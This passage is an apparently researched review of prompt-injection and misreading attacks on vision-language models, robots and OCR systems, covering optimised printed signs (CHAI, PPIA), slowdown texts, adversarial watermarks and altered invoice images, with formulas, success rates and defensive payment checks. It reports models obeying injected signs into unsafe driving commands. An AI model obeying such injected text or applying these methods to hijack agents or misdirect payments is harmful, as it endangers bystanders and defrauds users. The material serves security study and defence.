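People wrote the notes for the robot arm. CHAI, short for "Command Hijacking against embodied AI", automates the choice of wording and colours. Burbano and colleagues set this up as an optimisation problem. The attacker has *n* images, I₁ to Iₙ, of the sort that the system will see. A sign has wording *w* and appearance θ, and g(Iᵢ; w, θ) is image *i* with the sign added. If *p* is the system prompt and *f* gives the model's output, the attacker looks for the sign that achieves

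max over w, θ of Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ; w, θ)) = yᵢ*]

where yᵢ* is again the output that the attacker wants. The sum is the number of images on which the sign works.

The attacker is assumed to know the system prompt, perhaps from a leak. This is a considerable advantage because the search can take useful terms from the prompt.

CHAI works in two stages because there are too many possible signs to test them all. The background and letter colours alone allow about 280 trillion combinations, since each colour has 256 levels of red, green and blue.

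In the first stage, a second language model generates short phrases from a summary of the task, the system prompt, the attacker's goal and a word limit. The software adds each phrase to the images in plain, high-contrast colours and measures how often the target model gives the output the attacker wants. It gives these success rates to the second model before that model generates more phrases. Burbano and colleagues limited the resulting list to ten phrases.

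The second stage tunes the phrase and the colours together by the cross-entropy method. The software begins with a probability for each phrase and each range of colours, draws a batch of signs at random according to those probabilities, and tests them on the target model. It keeps the most successful signs and updates the probabilities:

new probability of option *j* = Σ γᵢ 1[sign *i* uses option *j*] / Σ γᵢ

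The sums run over the signs the search has kept, and the weight γᵢ allows for how likely the search was to draw sign *i*. With equal weights, a phrase that appeared on six of the ten best signs would have a probability of 0.6 in the next batch. After several rounds, most of the new signs resemble the ones that have worked best.

Burbano and colleagues also tried to measure the effects of wording and colour separately. For drone landing with GPT-4o, phrases from the list succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time in plain colours, while the complete method succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time. A phrase from the rival method SceneTAP succeeded only 6.3 per cent of the time, even with optimised colours. In the search for a police car, plain colours succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time, and optimising them raised this only to 92.0 per cent.

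Good wording was therefore essential, while colour mattered greatly in the landing task but little in the other. The gain in the landing task is unlikely to come from legibility, since plain black and white is already easy to read. But the plain-colour test used every phrase on the list, so part of the gain may come from choosing the best phrase rather than from colour.

An ordinary adversarial patch did much worse. The team computed one for the landing task with full access to LLaVA 1.6. It succeeded 10 per cent of the time when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image, and 40 per cent of the time when it covered 64 per cent. The main CHAI tests did not include LLaVA, so the comparison is rough.

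### Results on three tasks

The three main tasks involve different kinds of attack: a false statement in drone landing, an instruction in driving and a label in the vehicle search. Burbano and colleagues tested each with GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL 2.5. "Known" images are those the search used, and "unseen" images are new to it.

| Task | GPT-4o, known images | GPT-4o, unseen images | InternVL, unseen images |
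|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% (0.0% without sign) | 52.2% (21.9% without sign) |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% (2.1% without sign) | 51.3% (33.1% without sign) |
| Vehicle search | 92.0% | 91.0% (0.0% without sign) | 66.5% (15.0% without sign) |

(The Decoder gives 68.1 per cent for landing and 95.5 for the vehicle search, possibly from an earlier version of the study.)

The landing images come from a simulator called CARLA. Each shows an empty roof and a crowded one, and the team added the signs digitally. SceneTAP had a success rate of only 6.3 per cent on the known images with GPT-4o. It was designed to target one known picture at a time, so Burbano and colleagues had to adapt it for the landing task.

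They also optimised CHAI for single images to see what an attacker would gain from knowing the exact camera view. The success rate on those images rose to 84.4 per cent, but the same signs worked on only 48.4 per cent of unseen images. Signs optimised for several angles are slightly less effective in any one picture but much more reliable overall.

The driving task uses DriveLM, a research system in which a model receives photographs from six cameras, answers a series of questions about the scene and then chooses an action. The photographs show real streets, but the signs were added digitally. In one example, GPT-4o chose to brake for pedestrians when there was no added sign. With a sign ordering a left turn, it recommended turning even though people were crossing, and cited the traffic signal as the reason. Orders in Spanish and Chinese had the same effect in individual examples, but the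 team gives no success rates for them.

InternVL's driving result is much less impressive because almost two thirds of the apparent successes would probably have happened without a sign. Assuming the sign never discouraged the target action, it changed InternVL's answer to that action in about 27 per cent of the cases where the answer would otherwise have been different. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives about 82 per cent.

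The driving figures also don't measure danger directly. Burbano and colleagues defined the correct action for each scene as the model's most common output in eleven runs without a sign. They selected scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision, but an action that differs from the model's usual choice isn't always unsafe.

In the vehicle search, a program called CloudTrack finds the cars in a drone's picture, then uses a vision-language model to check whether each one matches a description. These images also come from CARLA. SceneTAP did quite well, with 77.0 per cent on the known images against CHAI's 92.0. This makes sense because an attacker can copy the label almost directly from the description of the wanted car. There is no such obvious word to use when a drone is choosing a roof, so CHAI's search is much more useful there.

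### Tests beyond single images

In most of these tests, nothing acts on the model's answer, so Burbano and colleagues built a version of the landing task in which the answer controls a drone in AirSim, a flight simulator. The drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when that roof had a sign. The camera and the sign were also simulated.

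The only CHAI test with hardware used a small robotic car. A second robotic vehicle stood in its path, so the right command was to stop. The team printed signs and put them either on the second vehicle or beside the route, then varied the lighting and positions.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

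The percentages are the share of trials in which the model gave the command to go forward. The team evaluated photographs from the car's camera, so the rates probably count wrong commands rather than collisions. In one reply, GPT-4o said the car could hit something if it moved forward, but recommended doing so because of the sign. The tests did not use a full-sized car, although the headline was about a self-driving car.

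A passer-by who puts up a printed sign would not know the model's system prompt. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also studies printed instructions, as does *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on smart glasses. In the latter study, the attacker knows what sort of place the wearer is in but not what the wearer will ask. The team put printed instructions in real indoor scenes, photographed them through Meta's glasses and gave the pictures to 12 models.

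One instruction was meant to make the model deny a hazard such as stairs. It worked every time on Qwen3-VL-235B, in 88 per cent of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none on the newer Gemini 3 Flash. But in 92 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash followed an instruction to describe a person negatively. A model's resistance to one printed order is evidently a poor guide to how it will handle another. The percentages are all consistent with only 26 trials per model and task. Li and colleagues also don't list rates for the same scenes without the printed text.

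### Signs that delay a decision

A sign can also cause trouble without changing the decision. Language models produce their answers one small piece, or token, at a time, so an answer with four times as many tokens takes roughly four times as long. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for scene text that makes a model reason for much longer than its task requires. They measured the effect as

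slowdown = response time with the text / response time without it

The system prompt asked for a driving decision in one sentence. The most effective texts combined problems largely unrelated to the scene, such as moral dilemmas and programming tasks, with demands for an explanation. Models began working on these problems and repeatedly revisited their conclusions. The models again confused data with instructions, but here the attacker doesn't care which action they choose.

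Finding such texts takes a lot of computation because a good one is slow to test. Han and colleagues started with 1,500 candidates. They split the most effective ones into parts and used a genetic algorithm to recombine the parts repeatedly, discarding weak candidates along the way. To save time, they usually generated only the first 32 tokens of each answer and scored them for words that tended to precede long answers. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response times.

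The team then tested the four best texts on 3,000 new road photographs, again adding the text digitally. Average slowdowns ranged from 1.15 to 2.24 times for Kimi-VL, from 1.81 to 3.11 for Qwen3-VL and from 2.25 to 6.96 for Gemma 3. The search had used Gemma 3, so only the Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL results show that the attack transfers to other models.

A long passage about community classes left response times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times the original, so the content of the text matters more than its length. The size of the effect is less certain. One of the four texts slowed Gemma 3 by a factor of 16.75 on a subset of 100 photographs, but none averaged more than 6.96 on the full set, so the result must depend heavily on the choice of images or the method of averaging.

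For a physical test, the team printed a text on A3 paper and put it about 1.9 metres from a camera on a robotic vehicle in an office. Kimi-VL took 4.74 times as long to answer, Qwen3-VL 2.06 times and Gemma 3 2.03 times. The test used one static scene with three repetitions and measured the models' response times, not the vehicle's driving.

The slowdown would probably matter little for emergency braking, because models like these are already too slow for that. In one example, an answer took 8.2 seconds with the harmless passage and 47.7 seconds with an optimised text. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 114 metres in 8.2 seconds. Slower robots that can wait a few seconds for a plan are more plausible targets. The texts are several sentences long, so a robot would need to be close to the sign, or have a very good camera, to read one.

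## Text that the machine misreads

The signs and sticky notes in the previous sections worked because models read them correctly. A misreading attack makes the model output the wrong text, which carries the error into anything that uses the text, such as a search index or a payment. Someone who checks the page afterwards may find nothing wrong with it.

### How a recogniser chooses a string

Older OCR programs cut a line into single characters and classified each one. Newer recognisers usually process the whole line. In a common design called connectionist temporal classification, the network divides the line into many narrow positions and gives each one a probability for every character and for a blank. The software then merges repeats and removes blanks, so "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat". Several sequences can produce the same string, so the probability of string *t* for image *x*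 is a sum over all of them:

p(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x)

Here *a* runs over the sequences that reduce to *t*, and aᵢ is the character or blank at position *i*.

Suppose a digit on an invoice covers two positions, with these probabilities:

| | "1" | "7" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second position | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The output is "1" if both positions are 1, or if one is 1 and the other is blank. Those probabilities add up to 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.38. The same sum for "7" is 0.31, so the recogniser outputs "1". If altered pixels exchange the 0.5 and the 0.4, the two totals change places and the output becomes "7". (Recognisers are normally much surer of a clean digit than this, so a real attacker has to move the probabilities further.)

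Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, demonstrated such attacks on Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program. They had full access to its network and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

−c · log p(t′ | x′) + ‖x − x′‖²

where t′ is the text the attacker wants. The first term falls as that text becomes more probable, the second rises as the image changes more, and the constant *c* sets the balance between them.

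Researchers made Tesseract read words as their opposites, such as "inferiority" for "superiority". Across 120 word pairs, the attack succeeded 79 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the font. They also altered a whole email so that Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". The new weekday matches the new date, so a check for nonsense in the output would probably miss the change.

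An altered word stopped fooling Tesseract when it was pasted into another document, because Tesseract's network uses the surrounding letters when it reads a word. The altered images also failed against other OCR programs. One of these, OCRopus, first turns every pixel black or white, which removes almost all of the alteration.

Altered pixels can also look like dirt on a clean white page. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, disguised them as a watermark and reported about the same success as earlier attacks. *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) later placed the watermark over the character that the attacker wants to change. Readers are used to seeing watermarks across text, so this hides the changes quite well. The attacker still needs complete knowledge of the recogniser.

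### Accents that people read past

Attackers can also alter the typed text itself. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes combining marks, which add an accent to the preceding letter. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) used these marks to attack systems that turn typed text into an image and then read the image. Developers had adopted this conversion to images as a defence because it defeats tricks that use invisible or look-alike characters.

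A genetic algorithm chose the marks and their positions. It started with 32 random arrangements, recombined them over ten rounds and kept the ones that degraded the model's output most. It needed no access to the model's weights, and against TrOCR, an OCR model from Microsoft, it used only the output text.

With five marks per text, TrOCR's output differed from the input by 12 characters on average, compared with almost none before. Copying the accents faithfully, or leaving them all out, would account for a difference of about five, so the marks must have disrupted the reading of other characters too. The errors carried over into a translation program that received TrOCR's output. Its quality score for English to French fell from 60.9 to 24.2. (A filter for toxic comments also failed, which matters for the moderation of distorted posts.)

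People coped much better. Boucher and colleagues asked 194 people to retype short sentences, leaving out the marks, and 93 to 98 per cent got each sentence right. The team gives no score for unmarked versions of the same sentences, so a small effect on readers could have gone unnoticed.

Deleting the combining marks before making the image stops the attack completely, at least in languages that can do without them. But the software needs the character codes to do this, and a scan contains none. The team suggests that a law firm could add marks to printed documents so that its opponents can't search the scans, but they did not test this on paper.

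### Models that write out the page

In generative OCR, a vision-language model writes out the contents of the page, one token at a time:

p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Each token depends on the image *x* and on everything the model has written so far. The earlier text helps the model read smudged words, but an error in it can affect the rest of the page. The model may skip a paragraph, repeat one endlessly or write plausible text that isn't in the image.

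Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, tested what an attacker could do with nothing but the text that such a system returns. The attacker either tries to ruin the transcription or tries to replace it with chosen text. The only target was DeepSeek-OCR, an open model. The team measured the similarity of two outputs *a* and *b* as

ρ = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where *M* is the number of characters in matching passages and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the outputs. Identical texts score 1.

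Without access to the network, the attacker has to find out by trial and error which changes to the page matter. The method adds a random pattern *u* to the whole page in one query and subtracts it in another, then compares the resulting scores L. Averaging over *q* patterns gives an estimate of the best direction:

g = (1/q) Σ [(L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)) / 2h] u

The constant *h* sets the strength of the patterns. With four patterns, each round takes eight queries, plus a ninth to check the result. Twenty rounds and one query for the original page take 181 queries in total, regardless of image size.

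The attack counted as a success only if ρ fell to 0.05 or less. None of the nine English pages in the main trial reached that level, and attempts to insert chosen text on Chinese pages did not change the output.

The most extreme failure occurred on one of DeepSeek's demonstration pages, which the team left out of the count. The output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated a passage and then printed parts of its own instructions. The similarity fell to 0.057, which means only about 1,000 characters still matched. The added length explains part of that drop, since a perfect copy followed by 20,000 extra characters would score only 0.44. The team also had not yet compared the attack with random noise or with repeated readings of the unaltered page, so some of the disruption may not have come from the search.

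The threshold is a poor guide to financial risk. If a transcription got one digit of an invoice total wrong, it would score above 0.999 and the attack would count as a failure. A page of gibberish would count as a success, even though any clerk would notice it.

Sun and colleagues believe their attack is the first on a generative OCR model to use only the model's output text. The earlier attack with combining marks did much the same to TrOCR, although TrOCR is a simpler model and the marks were visible.

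An attacker with full access to a model can do far more. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models that answer questions directly from a picture of a document. The tests used 1,000 invoices and assumed that the attacker knew each question in advance. When the attack targeted a single question with slight changes across the whole page, Pix2Struct gave the attacker's chosen answer nearly every time and Donut just under 80 per cent of the time. When the changes had to fit in one corner, as a stamp or logo might, the rate stayed near 100 per cent for Pix2Struct but fell below 20 per cent for Donut.

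The chosen answers were phrases such as "Unclear" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues say the method extends to sums of money, but they did not report testing this. Both models were already poor at reading these invoices, with average similarity scores of 51 and 41 per cent against the correct answers.

### Watermarks against current document readers

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied slowdowns) extended the watermark attack to larger vision-language models in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across digital pages, covering about 8 per cent of each, then adjusted only the pixels inside the letters to push the model's image vectors away from those of the clean page. The attack had full access to the part of the model that processes images but did not use the questions or the answers.

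The table gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly from the clean page but then got wrong or failed to answer.

| Model | Ordinary watermark | Random changes to watermark | Optimised watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 4.0% | 5.2% | 96.8% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B | 8.9% | 8.3% | 71.9% |

Fifteen volunteers judged all of the text legible on about 98 per cent of pages, with or without the optimised changes. The watermark doesn't have to cover the text to mislead a model. When nearly all of it was in empty areas, Qwen still failed on 99 per cent of questions, though InternVL failed on only 22 per cent.

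Watermarks designed for one model often worked on a closely related one. Those made for the InternVL model in the table caused 50.1 per cent of answers to fail on a smaller version, compared with 12.1 per cent for an ordinary watermark. Between two versions of LLaVA, the figures were 66.3 and 24.2 per cent. Watermarks barely transferred from Qwen to InternVL, where the figures were 12.3 and 9.5 per cent, and they transferred only slightly better in the reverse direction.

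The most informative result concerns MinerU2.5, which finds the text, tables and formulas on a page and then reads each region separately. The optimised watermark raised its text error from 0.06 to 0.84, where 0 is perfect. On a sample of 200 pages, Han and colleagues then had the program find regions on one version of a page, clean or attacked, and read the text from the other. It read attacked text almost normally when it used regions from the clean page, with an error of 0.07. When it used regions from the attacked page, the error was 0.84 even on clean text. The attack targeted the first stage, so its failure was expected, but the experiment shows that text can vanish from the output even when the reading stage works properly.

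### Boxes in the wrong place

Many companies pair OCR with a second model that identifies which words are the date, the supplier or the total. That model receives each word with a box giving its position. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much wrong boxes and wrong characters degrade such a model's performance. Each shifted box had to keep an overlap of at least 0.6 with the original, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

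The figures below show how many percentage points the F1 score fell for LayoutLMv3, a widely used model of this type. F1 combines the share of extracted fields that are correct with the share of real fields that the model found.

| Change | Forms (FUNSD) | Receipts (CORD) | Receipts (SROIE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes shifted at random | 7.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Boxes shifted by optimisation | 13.3 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
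| One character in ten replaced | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 |
| Optimised boxes, moved pixels and replaced characters | 29.2 | 18.4 | 28.2 |

Shifted boxes did more harm on forms, probably because an answer on a form makes sense only next to its question. Combining marks lowered scores by 16.8 points on forms and 22.4 on the CORD receipts, more than random replacements did.

Nguyen Tien and Le also tested the changes designed for LayoutLMv3 on other models. On forms, LayoutLMv2 lost 55.5 points from these changes and 40.8 from random ones. GeoLayoutLM lost 53.6 and 49.1, and ERNIE-Layout lost 6.7 and 4.5. A version of GPT-4.1 mini that received only the text and its positions lost 3.4 and 1.9. So the attacks transfer, but most of the loss comes from the models' general sensitivity to bad input.

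Whether this counts as an attack on documents is also debatable, because the team changed the boxes and characters that OCR passes to the next model, and an attacker with access to those could just type in a different amount. The results are more useful as a measure of how far OCR errors spread, whatever caused them. The MinerU2.5 experiment suggests that someone who can alter only the page image can cause such errors too.

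### Two layers of lettering

A typeface called Decoy Font needs no tuning against a particular model or its output, unlike the attacks above. Each character combines two letters, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. One image reads "SORRY ROBOT" in the outlines and "HAPPY HUMAN" in the shading.

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 such images and showed them to ten people and six commercial models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families. The percentages are the share of images in which a person or model read all the text in a layer correctly.

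| Reader and image size | Outlined text | Shaded text |
|---|---|---|
| People, 512 pixels wide | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Models, 512 pixels wide | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1.0% |
| People, 64 pixels wide | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, 64 pixels wide | 0% | 93.7–100% |

People read both layers of the larger image in 96.0 per cent of cases. The models missed the shaded text even when the prompt described the two layers and asked for each in turn. Some then supplied a second text, but it was usually unrelated to the real one. A system that requires an answer for every field on a form could make the same error.

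Whether this is an attack depends on how someone uses it. The typeface is meant to bait AI models, and a person could use it to hide a message from a machine. But nobody adjusted the images to any of the six models, and all six failed in the same way, which suggests that they share a limit of perception that an attacker can exploit. The altered words that fooled Tesseract, by contrast, did not work on other OCR programs.

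The models can recognise the shaded letters in the small images, where the outlines have disappeared. The most likely explanation is that sharp edges dominate the reading when both layers are visible. However, İncidelen and colleagues did not test the shaded text alone at full size, so the models might be bad at reading large, soft letters. The same weakness could affect ordinary documents with a stamp or watermark over the text, which the team suggests studying.

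### Files and paper

Nearly all of these results come from digital files. Printing and scanning blur fine detail, shift the image slightly and divide it into new pixels, so an attacker's small changes may disappear. The attacker can make the changes stronger, but then people are more likely to notice them and the software may reject the page.

Song and Shmatikov altered an image of the word "superiority" so that the OCR program Tesseract read it as "inferiority" even after they printed it on A4 paper and scanned it. To do this, they allowed for rescaling in their search and pushed Tesseract to a very high confidence in the wrong word. The changes were about five times as large as in the digital version, and the image looked much noisier. Tesseract also rejects images that it rates as low in quality, and it rejected more of them as the changes grew. Song and Shmatikov give one example of success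 on paper and no success rate.

The optimised watermarks have not been tested in print, but resizing the page weakened some of them. When the longer side of the page was limited to 1,280 pixels, Qwen's failure rate fell from 97.6 to 16.6 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for an ordinary watermark of the same size. InternVL's failure rate fell less, from 72.0 to 48.9 per cent. Designing the watermark for several sizes at once raised Qwen's rate at 1,280 pixels to 32.9 per cent.

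Combining marks and two-layer lettering are large enough to see, so they would probably survive a good scan, although neither team tested this. Machines can misread physical text without any computed changes, as with the "knitter" top in Bath or speed-limit signs that people have deliberately altered. Whether a change survives printing may not matter much for invoices, since a supplier can email an image file that nobody prints.

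### One wrong digit on an invoice

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 12 chairs at €85 and 4 desks at €120. The lines come to €1,020 and €480, which makes €1,500. VAT at 20 per cent adds €300, for a total of €1,800.

Suppose a supplier alters the image of a €1,800 invoice so that OCR reads the first digit of the total as 7. The extraction software enters €7,800 as the amount due, and the payment program transfers €6,000 too much. Printing €7,800 on the invoice would be easier, but anyone who looked at it could see the false figure. With the altered image, an auditor sees the correct total, and the supplier can blame the customer's software.

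A simple sum is enough to stop this payment, because €1,500 plus €300 is not €7,800. Other errors require different checks:

| What the software misreads | Do the sums still agree? | What catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Total of €1,800 as €7,800 | No | Adding the subtotal and VAT |
| 12 chairs as 72, with every amount changed to match | Yes | The purchase order, which lists 12 chairs |
| One digit of the supplier's bank account number | Yes | The number's check digits, or the account on file |
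| The invoice number, on a second copy of a paid invoice | Yes | Payment records, which show the order as fully paid |

To pass the arithmetic check, the attacker has to change the quantity, the line amount, the subtotal, the VAT and the total, which would come to €7,920. Controlling several answers at once is much harder than controlling one. In experiments by Pintore and colleagues, the success rate against Donut was close to zero with just two answers. The rate was higher against Pix2Struct, so checking against the purchase order is safer.

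International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a built-in check. Software converts the IBAN to one long number, which must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Misreading a single digit changes that number by d × 10ᵏ, where *d* is between 1 and 9 and *k* depends on the digit's position. Since 97 is prime and divides neither 10 nor any number from 1 to 9, the remainder always changes. But a valid IBAN belonging to someone else would pass, so the software should also compare the account with the one on file for that supplier.

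These checks need something to compare. If a program asks a document-reading model only for the amount due and then pays it, the program has no subtotal to add up and no quantity to compare with the order. Pintore and colleagues warn that fully automated systems could make unwanted payments, now that new protocols let AI agents make payments.

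## Size, angle and light: what a printed attack needs from the camera

An attacker who prints a sign can't control every pixel the model receives, as one who edits an image file can. Distance and the lens determine how large the letters appear, movement and poor light can smear or hide them, and software often compresses and shrinks the picture before the model processes it. Printed attacks can still work despite all this, as SceneTAP's photographed prints and CHAI's robotic car showed, but only within certain distances and angles. The SCAM photographs also suggest that digital tests can overstate the success of printed attacks.

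### How letters lose detail

What matters most for reading a sign is how many pixels each letter covers. For a letter of height *H* that faces the camera at distance *d*:

height in pixels = f × H / d, where f = W / (2 tan(φ/2))

Here *W* is the width of the picture in pixels and φ is the camera's horizontal angle of view. A camera with a 60-degree view and pictures 1,920 pixels wide has an *f* of about 1,663. A letter 10 centimetres tall appears 17 pixels tall at 10 metres and 8 pixels at 20 metres.

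Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how small text can get before models stop acting on it. They turned 1,000 written requests into images of black type on white, at 12 sizes, and gave them to four models. Mistral Large 3 complied with 15.0 per cent of the requests at 6 pixels, 67.9 per cent at 8 pixels and 73.5 per cent at 10 pixels. Larger type made almost no further difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off at about 10 pixels, though at a much lower rate. (The requests were for harmful content, which models often refuse, so only the changes with size are relevant here.)

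Type size includes the space above and below the letters, so capitals in 10- to 12-pixel type are only about 7 or 8 pixels tall. The text here was crisp and in an image file, and letters on a photographed sign probably need more pixels.

A sign's letters look narrower when the camera views them from the side. At an angle θ from head-on, they appear roughly cos θ times their full width, or 71 per cent at 45 degrees and 50 per cent at 60. Shiny paper can reflect a lamp or the sky into the lens, and the glare may hide letters that are otherwise large enough to read.

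Tilting a sign, as when a poster hangs crooked, leaves the letters the same size but can still make the attack less effective. When Balakrishnan and colleagues rotated their text by 30 degrees, the attack's success rate fell from 74.5 to 37.7 per cent for Mistral and from 18.0 to 8.3 per cent for Claude. GPT-4o's rate did not fall, but it was only 6 per cent without rotation.

Blur depends on how far the sign moves across the picture while the shutter is open. If a car travels at speed *v* towards a sign that stands a distance *x* to one side, the sign moves across the picture at

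f × x × v / d² pixels per second

If the camera above is on a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves across the image at about 690 pixels per second. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second smears the letters by less than a pixel, but an exposure of 1/50 of a second at dusk smears them by 14 pixels, nearly the full height of a 10-centimetre letter. A sign straight ahead blurs much less because it mostly grows in the image instead of moving across it.

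Compression is less of a problem for readable text. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space mainly by storing fine detail less exactly. Chang and colleagues found that ordinary JPEG compression cut the success of an attack that used faint computed noise from 94 per cent to under 4 per cent. They did not test written signs this way, but letters with thick, dark strokes should survive much better. Lower contrast and added noise made little difference to most of the models Balakrishnan and colleagues tested.

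### An attacker who doesn't know the question

Many attacks are designed for a known question, such as what object is in the picture. Someone who leaves a printed sign in a shopping centre can't know what a passing robot's user will ask. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, published in January 2026, describes PPIA, a method for this situation. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, the user's questions or the system's replies, but knows the name the system goes by and writes it on the sign.

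The idea of using the name came from a small trial with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese model. The researchers told each model that its name was Nova and asked it to count the traffic lights in a picture. The picture contained a written order to give a fixed answer instead, which ChatGPT and Claude followed but Gemini and Doubao did not. All four followed the order when it applied only to a system called Nova, and none did when it applied only to a system with a different name.

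The PPIA paper concludes that models tend to follow commands that match their identity. The trial supports this only weakly, since it reports single responses and no rates. The result with the wrong name is also uninformative, because a model that obeyed commands literally would do nothing if the command was addressed to another model. The better evidence is that Gemini and Doubao ignored the general command but followed the one with their name. The main tests used the correct name throughout, so we can't tell how much of the attack's success depended on it.

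PPIA uses a language model to write about 100 candidate phrases, each containing the system's name and the action the attacker wants. It then screens them for legibility. Software puts each phrase on an everyday object, such as a paper bag, and inserts the object into pictures of a scene at random positions, sizes and angles. An open model, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, tries to read the text back. The score for a phrase is

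L = (1/K) Σⱼ Σᵦ −log p(xᵦ* | previous tokens, image j)

where *K* is the number of pictures and xᵦ* is token *b* of the true phrase. The score is low when the reader considers the correct tokens likely, and PPIA picks the phrase with the lowest score.

This favors short phrases, because every extra token adds to the sum. If the reader's transcription stops early, the method compares only the part that overlaps with the true phrase, so an incomplete reading can score better than a complete one. A legible phrase also isn't necessarily persuasive. Still, phrases with low scores tended to work better when the team tried all 100 on ten models. In a physical check with three phrases on the same object, the most legible one worked best and the least legible one never worked.

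To choose a location, PPIA passes a series of pictures of the scene through CLIP. For each patch, it averages the attention from the class token over all the heads in the last layer, then over the whole series. It then picks the patch with the highest average among those the attacker can reach and legally use. This assumes that the target model will attend to much the same places as CLIP. In one physical test with the same object in three places, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time in the place with the least CLIP attention, 82 per cent in the next and 87 per cent in the place with the most.

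### Where the attack stops working

The researchers first tested PPIA in two simulators, Embodied City for streets and Habitat for indoor scenes. They used ten versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, mostly from 2024. The models had to answer questions, plan tasks or navigate, with more than 100 user requests in all. The attack's success rate was usually above 70 per cent, but it never exceeded 35 per cent against Claude 3.5 Haiku. Against GPT-4o mini in the city, it ranged from 20 per cent for questions to 95 per cent for navigation.

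English phrases worked best. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell only from 95 per cent in English to 87 or 88 in Chinese, French and Spanish, but with GPT-4 Turbo it fell from 98 to between 19 and 24.

The next table shows how size and angle affected success in the city simulator. Size is the share of the picture that the object carrying the text fills. "Tilted" means that the text was rotated sideways by 45 degrees, and "from the side" means a viewpoint 60 degrees from head-on.

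| Model | 13% of picture | 9% | 5% | 3% | Tilted | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 92% | 84% | 8% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 98% | 72% | 4% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 91% | 24% | 8% | 0% | 48% | 5% |

The rates dropped abruptly, but at different sizes for different models. GPT-4o almost stopped responding to the text when it shrank from 5 to 3 per cent of the picture, and Claude lost most of its vulnerability between 13 and 9 per cent. Ten volunteers who rated the text's readability from 1 to 5 gave it 4 at the 5 per cent size, where Claude never followed it, and 2 at 3 per cent. They gave the tilted text 5, so people don't share the models' difficulty with it.

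Shrinking the text often weakened the attack less indoors, where GPT-4o still followed the text 38 per cent of the time at the smallest size. But the indoor tests of size and angle may have used easier cases than the main trial, since the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 98 per cent at the largest size, compared with 56 to 86 per cent in the main indoor results.

For the physical tests, a small ground vehicle sent camera pictures to a server, where a model chose one of six commands, such as "stop" or "turn left". The vehicle drove in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road. Across six models, the overall success rate was between 80 and 98 per cent. It was much lower at longer distances and steep angles:

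| Model | 1 metre | 3 metres | 5 metres | 45° from the side | 60° from the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 69% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 77% | 21% | 78% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 53% | 3% |

The PPIA paper calls the attack "highly robust" to changes of viewpoint, which is hard to reconcile with success rates of 3 to 31 per cent at 60 degrees. At that angle, the rate against GPT-4o was 61 per cent in the simulator but 12 per cent on the vehicle. The use of real cameras and printed paper may explain the gap, but the two tests also differed in task and scene.

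Rough ground also reduced success sharply, to between 25 and 55 per cent on grassland, where the camera shook most. Darkness mattered less. Attacks succeeded 55 to 97 per cent of the time at nine in the evening, though the test compared times of day and did not isolate glare. The object carrying the text affected success unpredictably. Llama followed the text 60 per cent of the time on a paper bag but only 5 per cent on a screen, while the other five models followed it on the screen 98 per cent of the time.

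The distances are specific to this print and camera. Letters twice as tall would cover as many pixels at 10 metres as the originals did at 5. The paper gives neither the letter height nor the camera's resolution, so nobody can convert its results into a general limit in pixels.

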